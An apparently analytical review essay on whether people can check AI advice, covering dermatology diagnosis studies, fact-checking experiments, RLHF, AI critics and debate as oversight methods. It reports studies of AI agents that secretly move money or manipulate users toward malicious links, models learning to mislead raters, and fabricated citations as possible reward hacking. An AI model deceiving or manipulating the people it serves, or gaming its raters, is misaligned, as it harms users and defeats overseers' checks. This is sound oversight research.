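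Liu reanalyzed these results as part of a stress test of how well people perform when AI misleads them. On the five spots where the AI's advice was wrong, the dermatologists' accuracy fell from 51.0 to 43.9 percent, a loss of about one in seven of their right answers. Their starting accuracy on these spots was far higher than that of the primary care doctors.

The dermatologists mostly kept their own answers whether the AI was right or wrong. Their relative self-reliance (RSR) was about 86 percent, so they resisted most wrong advice, but their relative AI reliance (RAIR) was only 10 percent, so they also kept nearly all their wrong answers when the AI was right. Their checking ability was about −0.04, and advice raised their accuracy on all 24 spots by only about 1 point.

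The scoring may have made the dermatologists look slightly worse at checking the AI than they were. Küper and colleagues counted any answer near the middle of the scale as wrong. A dermatologist could therefore lose a right answer just by becoming less sure, but had to commit to the correct side to fix a wrong one. The spots with wrong advice also happened to be harder. Without AI, the dermatologists were right on 51 percent of them and 67 percent of the others. Measured instead by how far they moved the slider, the dermatologists followed correct advice slightly more than wrong advice.

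In a smaller experiment, dermatologists followed AI much more often but were hardly better at checking it. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy* (Maron, Utikal and colleagues, 2020) tested 12 dermatologists, who each classified 100 images as melanoma or mole. Their RAIR was 46 percent and their RSR 61 percent, which gives a checking ability of 0.07. Their accuracy still rose from 65.0 to 73.6 percent, because the AI was right in most disagreements. The AI alone scored 81.9 percent.

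These dermatologists could have caught many of the AI's errors without knowing more about skin, because the AI displayed its confidence. That confidence averaged 65 percent when only the AI was right and 33 percent when only the dermatologist was right. The dermatologists switched to its answer somewhat more often when it was confident, but they still gave up 39 percent of their right answers when it was wrong.

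Maron and colleagues found that the dermatologist and the AI made the same mistake in about 8 percent of cases. The dermatologists almost never changed their answer in these cases, and their average confidence in the wrong diagnosis rose from 62 to 70 percent after the AI agreed with them.

### Who defers most, and does it help to answer first?

Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if their final answer was wrong every time the AI was wrong. Without AI, deferential laypeople had been right 65.8 percent of the time, compared with 72.5 percent for other laypeople. Deferential doctors had also done worse than other doctors. The researchers conclude that the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead.

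That may be true, but the study's definition of deference partly guarantees the result. It counts people as deferential if they would have got the two photographs wrong even without the incorrect advice, and those mistakes also lower their unaided score. The two photographs account for up to 17 points of a layperson's total, so this could explain much of the difference of about 7 points.

The problem is worse for the doctors. A doctor who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5 percent of the time would still count as deferential about three times out of four, for getting two or three difficult photographs wrong. A fairer measure would include only people who had a right answer they could abandon.

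The researchers also tested whether people should see the AI's answer before or after forming their own. In the human-first version, participants answered, saw the AI's advice and could then revise their answer. In the AI-first version, they saw the advice from the start, then reconsidered their answer with the advice hidden. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two versions for either laypeople or doctors.

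Seeing the AI's output first seemed to make more people deferential. Among laypeople, the deferential share was 8.4 percentage points higher on average, but this was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for other differences. Among doctors, the largest increase was 19 points, for those who saw written explanations.

Columbia DBMI treats the effect on doctors as a weak point in their resilience, but the evidence is limited. Each of the eight combinations of order and explanation had about 19 of the 153 doctors, so a 19-point difference amounts to only three or four people. Asking doctors to answer first is still an easy precaution, and it also records when they and the AI disagree.

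### Weaker readers or harder cases?

Less skilled readers often gain more from AI. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (Krakowski, Kim and colleagues, 2024) pooled ten studies. With AI, clinicians who were not dermatologists recognized 79 percent of skin cancers, up from 66 percent, and correctly identified 81 percent of harmless spots, up from 70 percent. This was close to dermatologists' performance without AI. Dermatologists gained less from AI, about 5 percentage points on cancers and 8 on harmless spots.

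Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, found a similar pattern with an AI called PanDerm. They had 41 clinicians choose among seven diagnoses for images of pigmented spots. With PanDerm's help, accuracy rose by 17 points among the least competent clinicians, 12 points among the middle group and 6 points among the most competent.

Weak readers make many mistakes on cases that most specialists find easy, so AI doesn't necessarily help them most on hard cases. Suppose a family doctor sees 80 ordinary spots that nearly any dermatologist would recognize and 20 that puzzle dermatologists too. Without AI, she is right on 60 of the ordinary spots and 10 of the puzzling ones. The AI is right on 76 of the ordinary spots and 11 of the puzzling ones.

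If the weaker reader follows all the AI's advice, she gets 17 more answers right, 16 of them on ordinary spots. Her accuracy rises by 20 points on those but by only 5 on the puzzling ones. A dermatologist who was already right on 78 of the ordinary spots would gain very little. So the AI would help the weaker reader more, even though it would help no one much on the hardest cases.

Who can catch the AI's mistakes also depends on how puzzling the skin spot is. A dermatologist could catch most of its errors on ordinary spots, even if the family doctor could not, but a clinic might have nobody to ask about the puzzling ones.

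Experience is also an imperfect measure of skill. In the experiment by Küper and colleagues, dermatologists with five years of experience or less gained 0.7 points from AI, and those with more experience gained 1.1. The two groups had been about equally accurate without AI, so this comparison doesn't show whether weaker readers gain more than stronger ones.

Testing whether AI helps more on harder cases requires comparing how the same readers do on different cases. An experiment led by Tschandl and Rinner, *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), comes closest to this. In it, 302 people from 41 countries, most of them dermatologists or dermatology trainees, chose among seven diagnoses. Their accuracy rose from 63.6 to 77.0 percent when the AI gave a probability for each diagnosis.

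The researchers used response time as a sign of confidence. Experts gained 13.4 points from AI on cases where they were unsure and nothing where they were confident. These were the same experts, so differences in skill can't explain the gap. The result fits the potential gains in the German study, although confident experts were usually right already and so had little room to improve.

Readers also gained far more on some diseases than on others. The gain was 31.5 points for pigmented actinic keratoses and early surface cancers. These result from sun damage, and people often misdiagnose them. The AI seemed to use signs of sun damage in the surrounding skin, and the researchers suspected that people were looking only at the spot itself. When they taught 189 medical students to look at the surrounding skin too, the students' accuracy on these cases rose from 32.5 to 47.3 percent. The cases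 were hard partly because people had overlooked a clue they could learn to use.

Xu and colleagues also compared photographs on which people and the AI performed very differently. The AI tended to do better when the signs of disease were subtle, and people did better when the symptoms were atypical or the photograph contained something unexpected. These are only selected examples, but they suggest that a doctor has some reason to doubt the AI when she notices something odd in a photograph, whereas she would get no such warning from a subtle sign she had missed.

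Tschandl and Rinner found that when the AI disagreed with experts, the experts changed their diagnosis 54 percent of the time if they were unsure and 30 percent of the time if they were confident. These figures combine right and wrong advice, so they don't show whether experts were also worse at telling right advice from wrong when they were unsure.

The same team then tested the effect of wrong advice by taking cases where the AI's top diagnosis was correct and replacing it with a random wrong one. The median reader had gained 9.5 points from the normal advice but lost 6.3 points with the altered advice, and readers at every level of experience were vulnerable. However, a random wrong diagnosis may be easier to reject than a real AI error, which is more likely to resemble the right answer.

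The PanDerm experiments suggest that clinicians who check the AI's answers often don't improve on them. On the pigmented spots, clinicians with AI were right 80 percent of the time, and the AI alone was right 81 percent. In another experiment, 37 clinicians diagnosed photographs covering 128 skin conditions, and independent dermatologists scored their first diagnoses from 1 to 4. The clinicians averaged 2.83 without AI and 3.08 with it, but the AI alone averaged 3.6.

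Yan and colleagues see this as a sign that clinicians used the AI's advice selectively and kept their independence. They did, but by overruling the AI they lost about two-thirds of what they could have gained by accepting all its answers.

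## Can people check language models on the answers that most need checking?

A company that builds a language model needs ratings of far more answers than people can check carefully. It can have an AI rate most of the answers and ask people only about those where the AI is unsure. People can help if these cases are easier for them than for the AI, and if seeing the AI's work doesn't lead them into its mistakes. Two experiments with laypeople recruited online tested this, with quite different results.

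### Checking a chatbot's facts

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Raters, who could search the web, judged whether each sentence was accurate. The reference standard was the majority verdict of three people trained in fact-checking.

The researchers also built an AI fact-checker from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out relevant quotations, explained whether they supported each claim and gave a verdict on the sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded badly formatted results. They took the most common verdict as the AI's answer and the share of runs that reached it as the AI's confidence. This confidence roughly matched how often the AI was right.

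Over all the sentences, the AI was right 87.7 percent of the time, individual raters 75.1 percent, and a majority vote among several raters 80.6 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 percent or lower, the majority vote was right more often than the AI, 71.3 percent of the time against 60.5. The vote's accuracy was 9 points lower on these sentences than on the full set, while the AI's was 27 points lower. Using the majority vote on the 280 sentences and the AI's verdict on the rest gave an accuracy of 89.3 percent, better than either alone.

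The gain may be slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the 62 percent cutoff using the same sentences on which they measured the gain. Also, fewer than half of the AI's mistakes were on sentences where its confidence was below the cutoff. The totals imply that it made about 236 mistakes, and that no person would have checked about 125 of them because its confidence was above the cutoff. Even if the raters had judged all 280 sentences below the cutoff perfectly, the combined accuracy would have been only about 93.5 percent.

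### Quotations, reasoning or a verdict?

The researchers then tested whether the AI fact-checker could help people with the doubtful sentences, even though it judged them less accurately than people did. Ten groups, averaging 72 people each, saw either no AI output or one of nine displays based on it. The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences. "Better" and "worse" mean a statistically significant difference from raters without AI.

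| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change | 68.7% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% (better) | 64.0% (no clear change) | 73.3% (better) |
| Quotations and reasoning, no verdict | Better | No clear change | No clear change |
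| Verdict only | Better | No clear change | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse | No clear change |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% (better) | About 45% (worse) | 69.8% |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% (better) | Worse | No clear change |
| Two opposing arguments | No clear change | No clear change | 64.9% |

(The figure of 45 percent is not in the paper, but follows from the others.)

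Search results alone made little difference to raters' accuracy, although raters spent longer on them than on any other display. Overall accuracy rose significantly only when the display also included the quotations that the AI had picked out as most relevant. Raters who saw this display were not shown the AI's verdict. The display improved their accuracy when the verdict was right and did not reduce it when the verdict was wrong.

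That makes sense if the AI sometimes found good evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it, because a rater who saw only the evidence could still draw the right one. The researchers' software also made sure that every quotation appeared word for word in the search results, so the rater only had to judge whether the quotations were trustworthy and settled the question. This is much less work than searching from scratch.

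Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped raters most when the verdict was right and hurt them most when it was wrong, even though the researchers had warned them several times that the AI's output could be misleading. Raters who saw the AI's confidence alongside its verdict still did worse when the verdict was wrong. That confidence was between 50 and 62 percent on all 280 sentences, so they could see that the AI was close to guessing.

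The fuller display seems to have made people more willing to change their answers, but not much worse at checking. Compared with raters who worked alone, those who saw quotations, reasoning and verdict made about 51 percent fewer mistakes when the AI was right, and gave about 27 percent fewer right answers when it was wrong. These figures give a checking ability of roughly 0.24, compared with about 0.3 for raters who saw only search results and quotations. Both estimates are rough, but they are well above the near-zero results for laypeople who judged hotel reviews or art.

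Which display is best therefore depends on how often the AI is right. Compared with quotations alone, the fuller display added about 7 points when the AI's verdict was right and subtracted about 19 when it was wrong. If people always responded this way, the fuller display would be better wherever the AI was right more than about 74 percent of the time. On sentences where the AI was more confident, people did do better with some of the other displays than with quotations alone, but the AI did better still without human help.

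The evidence that quotations are the best form of help is not very strong. The difference between 73.3 and 69.8 percent was not statistically significant. The improvement over unaided raters was significant on its own (p = 0.023), but it was the best of nine comparisons, and a standard correction for that many would require p below about 0.006. The evidence that the fuller displays caused overreliance is much stronger (p < 0.001).

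The display with two opposing arguments showed raters one AI output arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it was inaccurate. This is a single-turn debate, in which neither side answers the other. Raters may have ignored the display because it contained twice as much text as the next longest one. The researchers also hadn't trained the AI to argue both sides, so the result provides little evidence about debates with several turns.

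Lack of effort doesn't seem to fully explain overreliance. In a further test, the researchers promised to double raters' pay if they got at least 80 percent of their answers right. On the sentences the AI got wrong, unaided raters did somewhat better with the bonus (67.1 percent correct) than without it (61.4 percent). But even with the bonus, raters who saw the AI's quotations, reasoning and verdict did much worse on those sentences than unaided raters did.

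### Practice made the help unnecessary

Jain and colleagues next collected more ratings, this time with search results and quotations. The new majority vote was right on 84.5 percent of the 280 doubtful sentences. Combined with the AI's verdicts on the rest, it gave an accuracy of 91.3 percent, compared with 89.3 percent using the first round of unaided votes.

However, people from the earlier rounds could take part again, so the raters had probably become better at the task. A final round tested raters with and without help at the same time. Individual raters without help were right on 74.1 percent of the doubtful sentences, up from 67.3 percent. Search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the fullest display, which included the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0 percent.

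In that round, combining the AI's verdicts with majority votes was 90.3 percent accurate when raters worked alone and 90.5 percent accurate when they saw quotations. Much of the earlier rise from 89.3 to 91.3 percent may therefore have come from practice. The last round had fewer votes per sentence, so its totals aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, but its two conditions can be fairly compared with each other.

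Practice improved these raters about as much as the best display had, which is good news for oversight. But practice also changed the effect of the fullest display. It had done no measurable harm to overall accuracy when raters were new to the task, but it became harmful once they had more right answers that it could turn into wrong ones. A company therefore can't test a form of assistance once and assume that it will keep working.

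### Eight harder kinds of question

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test, which Jain directed, and reported it in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They took 1,886 questions from nine datasets and collected answers from 420 laypeople and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The questions covered graduate-level science, logic puzzles, long stories, facts people could look up, and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone.

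The researchers dropped one dataset of factual questions because the AI got 98.3 percent of them right. They used some of the remaining questions to set the rules for combining human and AI answers and kept 952 for the test. The AI was right on 68.9 percent of these, the raters' majority vote on 49.9 percent, and the best combination on 69.3 percent.

The gain was tiny partly because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 percent of questions. If someone had known which questions those were, human answers could have added about 9 points. The actual gain was 0.4 points, or four questions.

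The researchers also tested two kinds of help on the questions where the AI was least confident, including 122 in the test set. The AI was right on only 37.7 percent of these, and individual raters were right on 28.4 percent. Another 46 people, who saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each, were right 38.3 percent of the time.

About two-thirds of this improvement came from questions the AI got right, where accuracy rose from 43.5 to 60.9 percent. On questions the AI got wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3 to 24.6 percent, which could easily be chance. People adopted the AI's suggestion 77 percent of the time when it was right and 61 percent when it was wrong.

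Xu, Dahmani and colleagues call this overreliance. It shows that people checked the AI's suggestions poorly, but not that the suggestions made their answers worse. Their accuracy didn't fall when they saw the suggestions. Without help, they got four out of five of these questions wrong, so, like the primary care doctors who diagnosed rashes, they had few right answers that a bad suggestion could change.

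In the individual questions the researchers read, suggestions seemed to help when they made an answer easier to check, for example by giving people something definite to look for in a long story. They seemed to do harm on tedious questions, where people could have found the answer by working carefully but took the suggestion as a shortcut. People also tended to favor the first suggestion, even when the second was right.

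This experiment had much less statistical power than its size suggests. If the true gain from combining human and AI answers were 0.4 points, the test would have only about a 5 percent chance of detecting it, so it can't rule out a somewhat larger gain or no gain. All the raters were laypeople, who had little chance of checking answers in graduate-level chemistry, and experts might have caught far more of the AI's errors. The researchers also tested only one AI model, which may have seen some of these public questions during training.

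### Why did the results differ?

Raters could search the web in both experiments, but how useful their searches were may explain part of the difference. A layperson can find a reliable page on whether strawberries are a good source of vitamin C, but probably can't find one that settles how to synthesize an unfamiliar molecule.

On FACTS Search, a set of questions in the later experiment designed for web search, adding unaided human answers raised accuracy from 86.7 to 88.3 percent. Jain and colleagues found the same 1.6-point gain with unaided raters. The gain accounts for three of the four correct answers that people added in the whole test. Three questions are a very small sample, but the two experiments may agree more than their headline results suggest, since in both people could add something on facts they could look up.

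The cases where the AI had low confidence also differed between the experiments. In the first, they were sentences that were hard for the AI but considerably easier for people, while in the second they were mostly questions that were hard for both. Among the low-confidence cases that the AI got wrong, unaided raters were right on 61.5 percent of the sentences in the first experiment but only 19.3 percent of the questions in the second.

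Part of that gap comes from the format. Jain and colleagues reduced every rating to "accurate" or "inaccurate", so random guessing would be right half the time, and a rater who realized that the AI's answer was wrong also knew the right one. Many questions in the later experiment had several answer choices or none, so a rater who spotted the AI's mistake still had to find the right answer.

The two experiments also gave people different kinds of help. One gave them quotations to reason from, while the other gave them two candidate answers with explanations, which are mostly conclusions to choose between. Neither experiment tested both kinds of help on the same questions, so it's unclear how much this difference mattered.

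A widening gap between AI and human ability may matter more in the long run. The AI was 7 points more accurate than the raters' majority vote in the first experiment and 19 points more accurate in the second. Both experiments used models that are now old, and stronger models will probably make fewer mistakes that laypeople can catch unaided.

### When the AI may be deceiving someone

Three of the later experiment's datasets are especially relevant to oversight. Raters read an AI assistant's conversation or a record of its actions and judged whether it behaved suspiciously. In one dataset, a supposed tutor tried to get a student to click a suspicious link or reveal a researcher's email address. In another, an AI agent carried out an ordinary office task and sometimes also secretly did something harmful. In the third, an assistant sometimes defended false answers to factual questions.

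The AI's confidence did not indicate whether it had judged these conversations correctly. If we compare a correct judgment with an incorrect one, the AI was more confident in the correct one only about half the time, which is no better than chance. On the benchmark as a whole, the figure was about 80 percent. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried 39 ways of calculating or adjusting the confidence, and none did noticeably better than chance on the deception datasets.

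Recalibration can't solve this problem. If an AI gives 90 percent confidence to answers that are right 70 percent of the time, its developers can correct the number. But if it is equally confident in its right and wrong answers, correcting the number won't show which answers a person should check.

People might have had more to contribute in the conversations with the supposed tutor. They tended to notice social manipulation, such as steering the conversation toward someone's email address, while the AI tended to notice technical threats, such as suspicious links. The raters' majority vote was right on 83.3 percent of these conversations, and the AI was right on 81.7 percent.

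Raters did much worse with the office agents. Their majority vote was right in only 42.2 percent of cases, compared with 57.8 percent for the AI. About two-thirds of these agents had done something harmful, so a rater who called all of them suspicious would have been right more often than either. Humans and the AI disagreed about 60 percent of these cases, but their disagreement is useful only if someone can tell who is right.

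In the other kind of help that the researchers tested, GPT-5-mini divided each question into about nine smaller ones, people answered those where its confidence was low, and the model then produced a final answer. This worked fairly well for questions that required several separate facts, but the final answer was wrong for all 17 deception cases in the low-confidence test set.

The AI had split the wrong problem into questions. In one case, a tutor discussed gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini produced ten questions about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, and none about the tutor's behavior. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorized account. GPT-5-mini produced 14 questions about spreadsheets and payments, answered them all with high confidence and asked people nothing. Better instructions might fix this fault, but if an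 AI decides what people need to check, they may never see the part it has misunderstood.

### Training on ratings that people could not check

Ratings like these can also become training data. When the AI fact-checker was wrong about a doubtful sentence, raters who saw its quotations, reasoning and verdict erred about 55 percent of the time, compared with 38.5 percent for unaided raters. A company that trained on the assisted ratings would treat more of the AI's errors as human judgments.

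The usual way to train on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers train a scoring program, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well. The reward model can also learn the raters' mistakes.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made models better at convincing people under time pressure, but hardly any better at answering correctly. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems with that experiment. In its reading test, the software had cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, the language model couldn't have worked out the answers to 86 to 88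 percent of the questions. The reward model didn't see the stories. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

Chandna and his coauthors reran one version of the reading test with the full stories, a newer language model and some other changes. In their version, training raised the model's accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. They did not repeat the human evaluation of the answers or the programming test. They also accept that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead people, and note that this has happened in practice with models trained on feedback from ordinary users rather than paid raters.

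In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers argue that hiding the stories from the reward model was realistic because human raters often don't have time to read a long source. This fairly describes many raters, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model that has to answer, although the researchers say that cutting off long texts is common in training too.

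When Chandna and his coauthors shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, training barely raised accuracy above chance. In the original setup, the model's scores had risen while its accuracy fell, but that no longer happened. Uninformed scoring therefore failed to teach the model to answer correctly, though it didn't clearly teach it to mislead. Even this conclusion is uncertain, because both the reward model and the model in training lacked the full story.

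Newer evidence comes from made-up citations, which look as good as real ones to a rater who doesn't look them up. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to openly available models at different stages of training. The rate of made-up citations was 4.8 percent before the models had any training in following instructions or pleasing raters, and 56.7 percent afterward. Asking for sources sharply increased the rate in models with this training but not, on the whole, in those without it.

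Naboulsi also built a simple program that scored answers on features such as the number of citations, without checking whether the citations existed. It gave higher scores to the answers of the models with later training 86 percent of the time, mainly because those answers had more citations. A hurried rater might also reward citations without checking them.

This is only indirect evidence that unchecked ratings cause models to invent sources. Naboulsi predicted that the later training would increase fabrication most on the questions that most encouraged making up a source, but it did not. The models may simply have learned to follow instructions, and so give references when asked even if they have no real ones to give. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train copies of the same model on different ratings, for example one copy on ratings from people who had looked up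 every reference and another on ratings from people who had not.

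## Can AI critics and debates help people judge what they could not judge alone?

If raters can't check an answer on their own, a company could give them an AI that looks for flaws in the answer, or two AIs that argue about it. To test whether this helps, researchers need questions that the raters can't judge but somebody else can.

### Letting experts keep the score

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes how to set up such a test, building on a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. Researchers choose a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model without help from the experts, who only score the results at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model. Anyone overseeing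 an AI that outperforms every expert will be in the same position, except that nobody will be there to score the results.

In their own trial, Bowman and colleagues used published answer keys instead of experts. Participants could question a chatbot made by Anthropic, the AI company where most of the researchers worked. One group answered multiple-choice exam questions, many of which needed specialist knowledge. The other group had five minutes to answer each question about a story of about 5,000 words, too little time to read it.

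| Percent correct | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Chatbot alone (best method) | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the chatbot | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the chatbot scored about 10 points higher than the chatbot's best result. This was encouraging, but each column comes from only four people, because the researchers dropped a fifth person from each group for doing better alone than the chatbot did. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, so they could learn when to trust the chatbot. They were still overconfident. When their combined vote on an exam question carried the maximum confidence of 99 percent, it was right 81 percent of the time.

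The two tasks were hard for different reasons. On the story questions, people mainly had an information gap. They could understand the story but had no time to read it, so they asked the chatbot for quotations and looked these up in the text. The family doctor has a skill gap. She has the same photograph as the program but may not know what it means, and a quotation won't help her much. Only a skill gap makes a case hard in the sense that matters here. The exam questions come closer to a skill gap, since participants often could not confirm what the chatbot told them.

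Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the exam results and found that people were less likely to answer correctly after longer conversations with the chatbot. They suspect that participants did well mostly by answering what they knew and deferring to the chatbot on the rest. They may be right, but people probably also talked longer about harder questions, which could explain the same pattern.

The same team then ran an experiment in which participants had little relevant knowledge of their own. They asked 192 people two-choice questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. People were right 55 percent of the time alone and 71 percent after questioning a language model, whose own answers were right 75 percent of the time. The model's answer was wrong 192 times, and people still answered correctly in 72 of those cases. In 20 of the 72, the model switched to arguing for the right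 answer during the conversation. In another 40, people noticed that the model had contradicted itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. Recchia and colleagues warn that a more capable or deceptive model might not contradict itself.

More time and better pay didn't solve the problem. In a second experiment, 106 freelancers each saw GPT-4's answers to 48 such questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. Those with the list were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for those without it. Experts thought only about 40 percent of the suggestions would be useful to a non-expert. After their research, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Ten other people who did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers also scored 73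 percent, and two of them scored higher than any of the 106 who had seen the answers.

### How a critic works

An AI critic reads a question and a proposed answer, then comments on what is wrong with the answer, usually pointing to a particular passage. A person decides whether each comment is right and how much it matters, and rates the answer accordingly.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and a critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game. Someone who had missed this could easily confirm it, because the story's closing words named the game.

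A critic is useful only if its comments are easier to judge than the whole answer. Saunders and colleagues state this assumption, and note that confirming a bug in a computer program is easier than finding one. The assumption is reasonable when the critic points out an overlooked detail, but much less safe for a comment such as "this mole is too irregular to be benign", which takes nearly as much skill to judge as the mole itself.

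Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarize one aspect of a short text and to criticize those summaries. People found about 50 percent more flaws when they saw the models' critiques. Critiques also helped people find the planted flaw 50 percent more often in summaries that others had written to mislead. These readers could have found most of the planted flaws by reading more carefully, so the critiques mainly made up for limited attention. Counting flaws also doesn't show whether people judged the summaries more accurately overall.

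### Real bugs and imaginary ones

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested critics on harder material in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to find errors in code written by ChatGPT. To know where the errors were, they paid programmers to insert subtle bugs and describe each one. Other programmers, with a median of five years' experience in the language, then reviewed the code. They could run it and look things up, and typically took about 50 minutes per program. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did.

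The reviewers could see all the code, so they had no information gap. McAleese and colleagues think they missed bugs mainly because their reviews were short, not because they lacked skill. Missing specialist knowledge came second, followed by bugs that were simply hard to spot. As with the summaries, much of the critic's help came from its thoroughness.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist and complained about trivial ones. Critics that listed more problems caught more real bugs but also reported more false ones. A developer can adjust this balance, but the researchers didn't know which setting would produce the best training data.

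Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments could reject some of its false criticism. They often deleted some comments and occasionally added their own. Their final reviews covered the serious problems about as well as CriticGPT's and much better than those of people working alone. They contained fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, though more than those of people working alone. The radiologists in the stroke experiment similarly rejected many false marks, and in both cases the AI pointed to a specific place that a person could inspect. But McAleese and colleagues don't report whether people rejected fewer false comments on the code they found hardest.

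The researchers also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, most of it not code, that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second rater reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24 percent of these cases, the second rater agreed that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings only 6 percent of the time.

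This comparison probably exaggerates how much the critic improved people's judgment. The 24 percent covers only answers the critic picked out, while the 6 percent comes from "flawless" answers in general. Without expert scores, it's also unclear how many of the second raters were right to agree with the critic. Someone who couldn't judge the answer alone might accept a false criticism as readily as a true one.

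### How a debate works

A lone critic has nobody to answer it. In a debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a way to supervise AI, two equally capable models defend opposing answers:

1. Each model receives an answer to defend and makes its opening case.
2. Over several rounds, each model attacks the other's arguments and defends its own.
3. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI, chooses the more convincing side.
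4. If developers are using the debate for training, they reward the model that won.

Debate rests on the hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie. An argument for a false conclusion must go wrong somewhere. If the opponent can find the faulty step, the judge only has to judge that step, even if the whole argument is too long or technical to follow. Debate, like an AI critic, therefore depends on the disputed step being easier to judge than the full answer.

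Mathematical analyses show that some forms of debate need only a few human judgments to catch a false claim. But *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that real people may carry out a check incorrectly. Its guarantees therefore depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person makes a mistake in the check, and someone has to estimate both rates for each use.

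Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer the researchers assign it. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who always believes the adviser scores 50 percent.

Debate did better than consultancy in early experiments by Michael and colleagues in 2023 and Khan and colleagues in 2024, but the debaters could read a story hidden from the judges. Khan and colleagues also found that stronger advisers made judges less accurate in consultancies, because judges agreed with them more often. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues used weak AI models as judges on a wider range of tasks. They found that when no information was hidden from the judge, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer directly. Jain and colleagues conclude from the early research that debate helps only when the debaters know something the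 judge doesn't.

### People judging disputed claims

Newer experiments test people on questions that are hard mainly for reasons other than a hidden text. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people recruited online to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were skeptical.

The participants judged each claim true or false, went through three rounds of either a debate or a consultancy, in which they could ask questions, and then judged the claim again. The AI was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It could cite reference sources, so part of its advantage over the participants was still access to information.

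Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent over 448 debates and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent over 448 consultancies. The published figures imply that people corrected about 45 percent of their wrong answers after both debates and consultancies, but gave up only about 15 percent of their right answers after a debate, compared with 31 percent after a consultancy. Hearing the other side protected people from a misleading adviser but didn't help them fix more of their mistakes.

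This adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, so it misled people more often than an ordinary AI system would. People ended up right about 84 percent of the time when it argued for the right answer and about 37 percent of the time when it argued for the wrong one. If they had responded the same way to an adviser that was right more than about 70 percent of the time, they would have done at least as well as they did with debate.

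Recchia and colleagues make a similar objection to using consultancy as the standard of comparison. In practice, people know which answer the AI prefers and that it is usually right, so an oversight method should improve on just hearing that answer. In 2025 the researchers knew of no published experiment in which a method had done this with human judges and a leading model. In their own experiment with law, medicine and Lojban, half of the participants also saw the model's arguments for both answers. This group was right 73 percent of the time and the others 69 percent, which was not a significant difference. The group did better than the others when the model's own answer was wrong, though the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

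Rahman and colleagues also sorted people by how confident they were at the start:

| Initial confidence | Wrong answers corrected: debate | Wrong answers corrected: consultancy | Right answers given up: debate | Right answers given up: consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 61.5% | 53.6% | 11.8% | 40.7% |
| Moderate | 50.0% | 46.5% | 20.2% | 35.6% |
| High | 33.3% | 41.9% | 13.1% | 26.7% |

A rough measure of how well people knew which answers to change is the share of wrong answers they corrected minus the share of right answers they gave up. After debates, it was about 50 points for people with low confidence, 30 for moderate and 20 for high. Debate therefore seemed to help people's judgment most where they had been least sure, which is the opposite of the worry that people are least able to check AI help where they most need it. But the low-confidence group may have included as few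 as 30 debates, and people who feel unsure about a claim aren't necessarily likely to get it wrong.

### Debates without sources to quote

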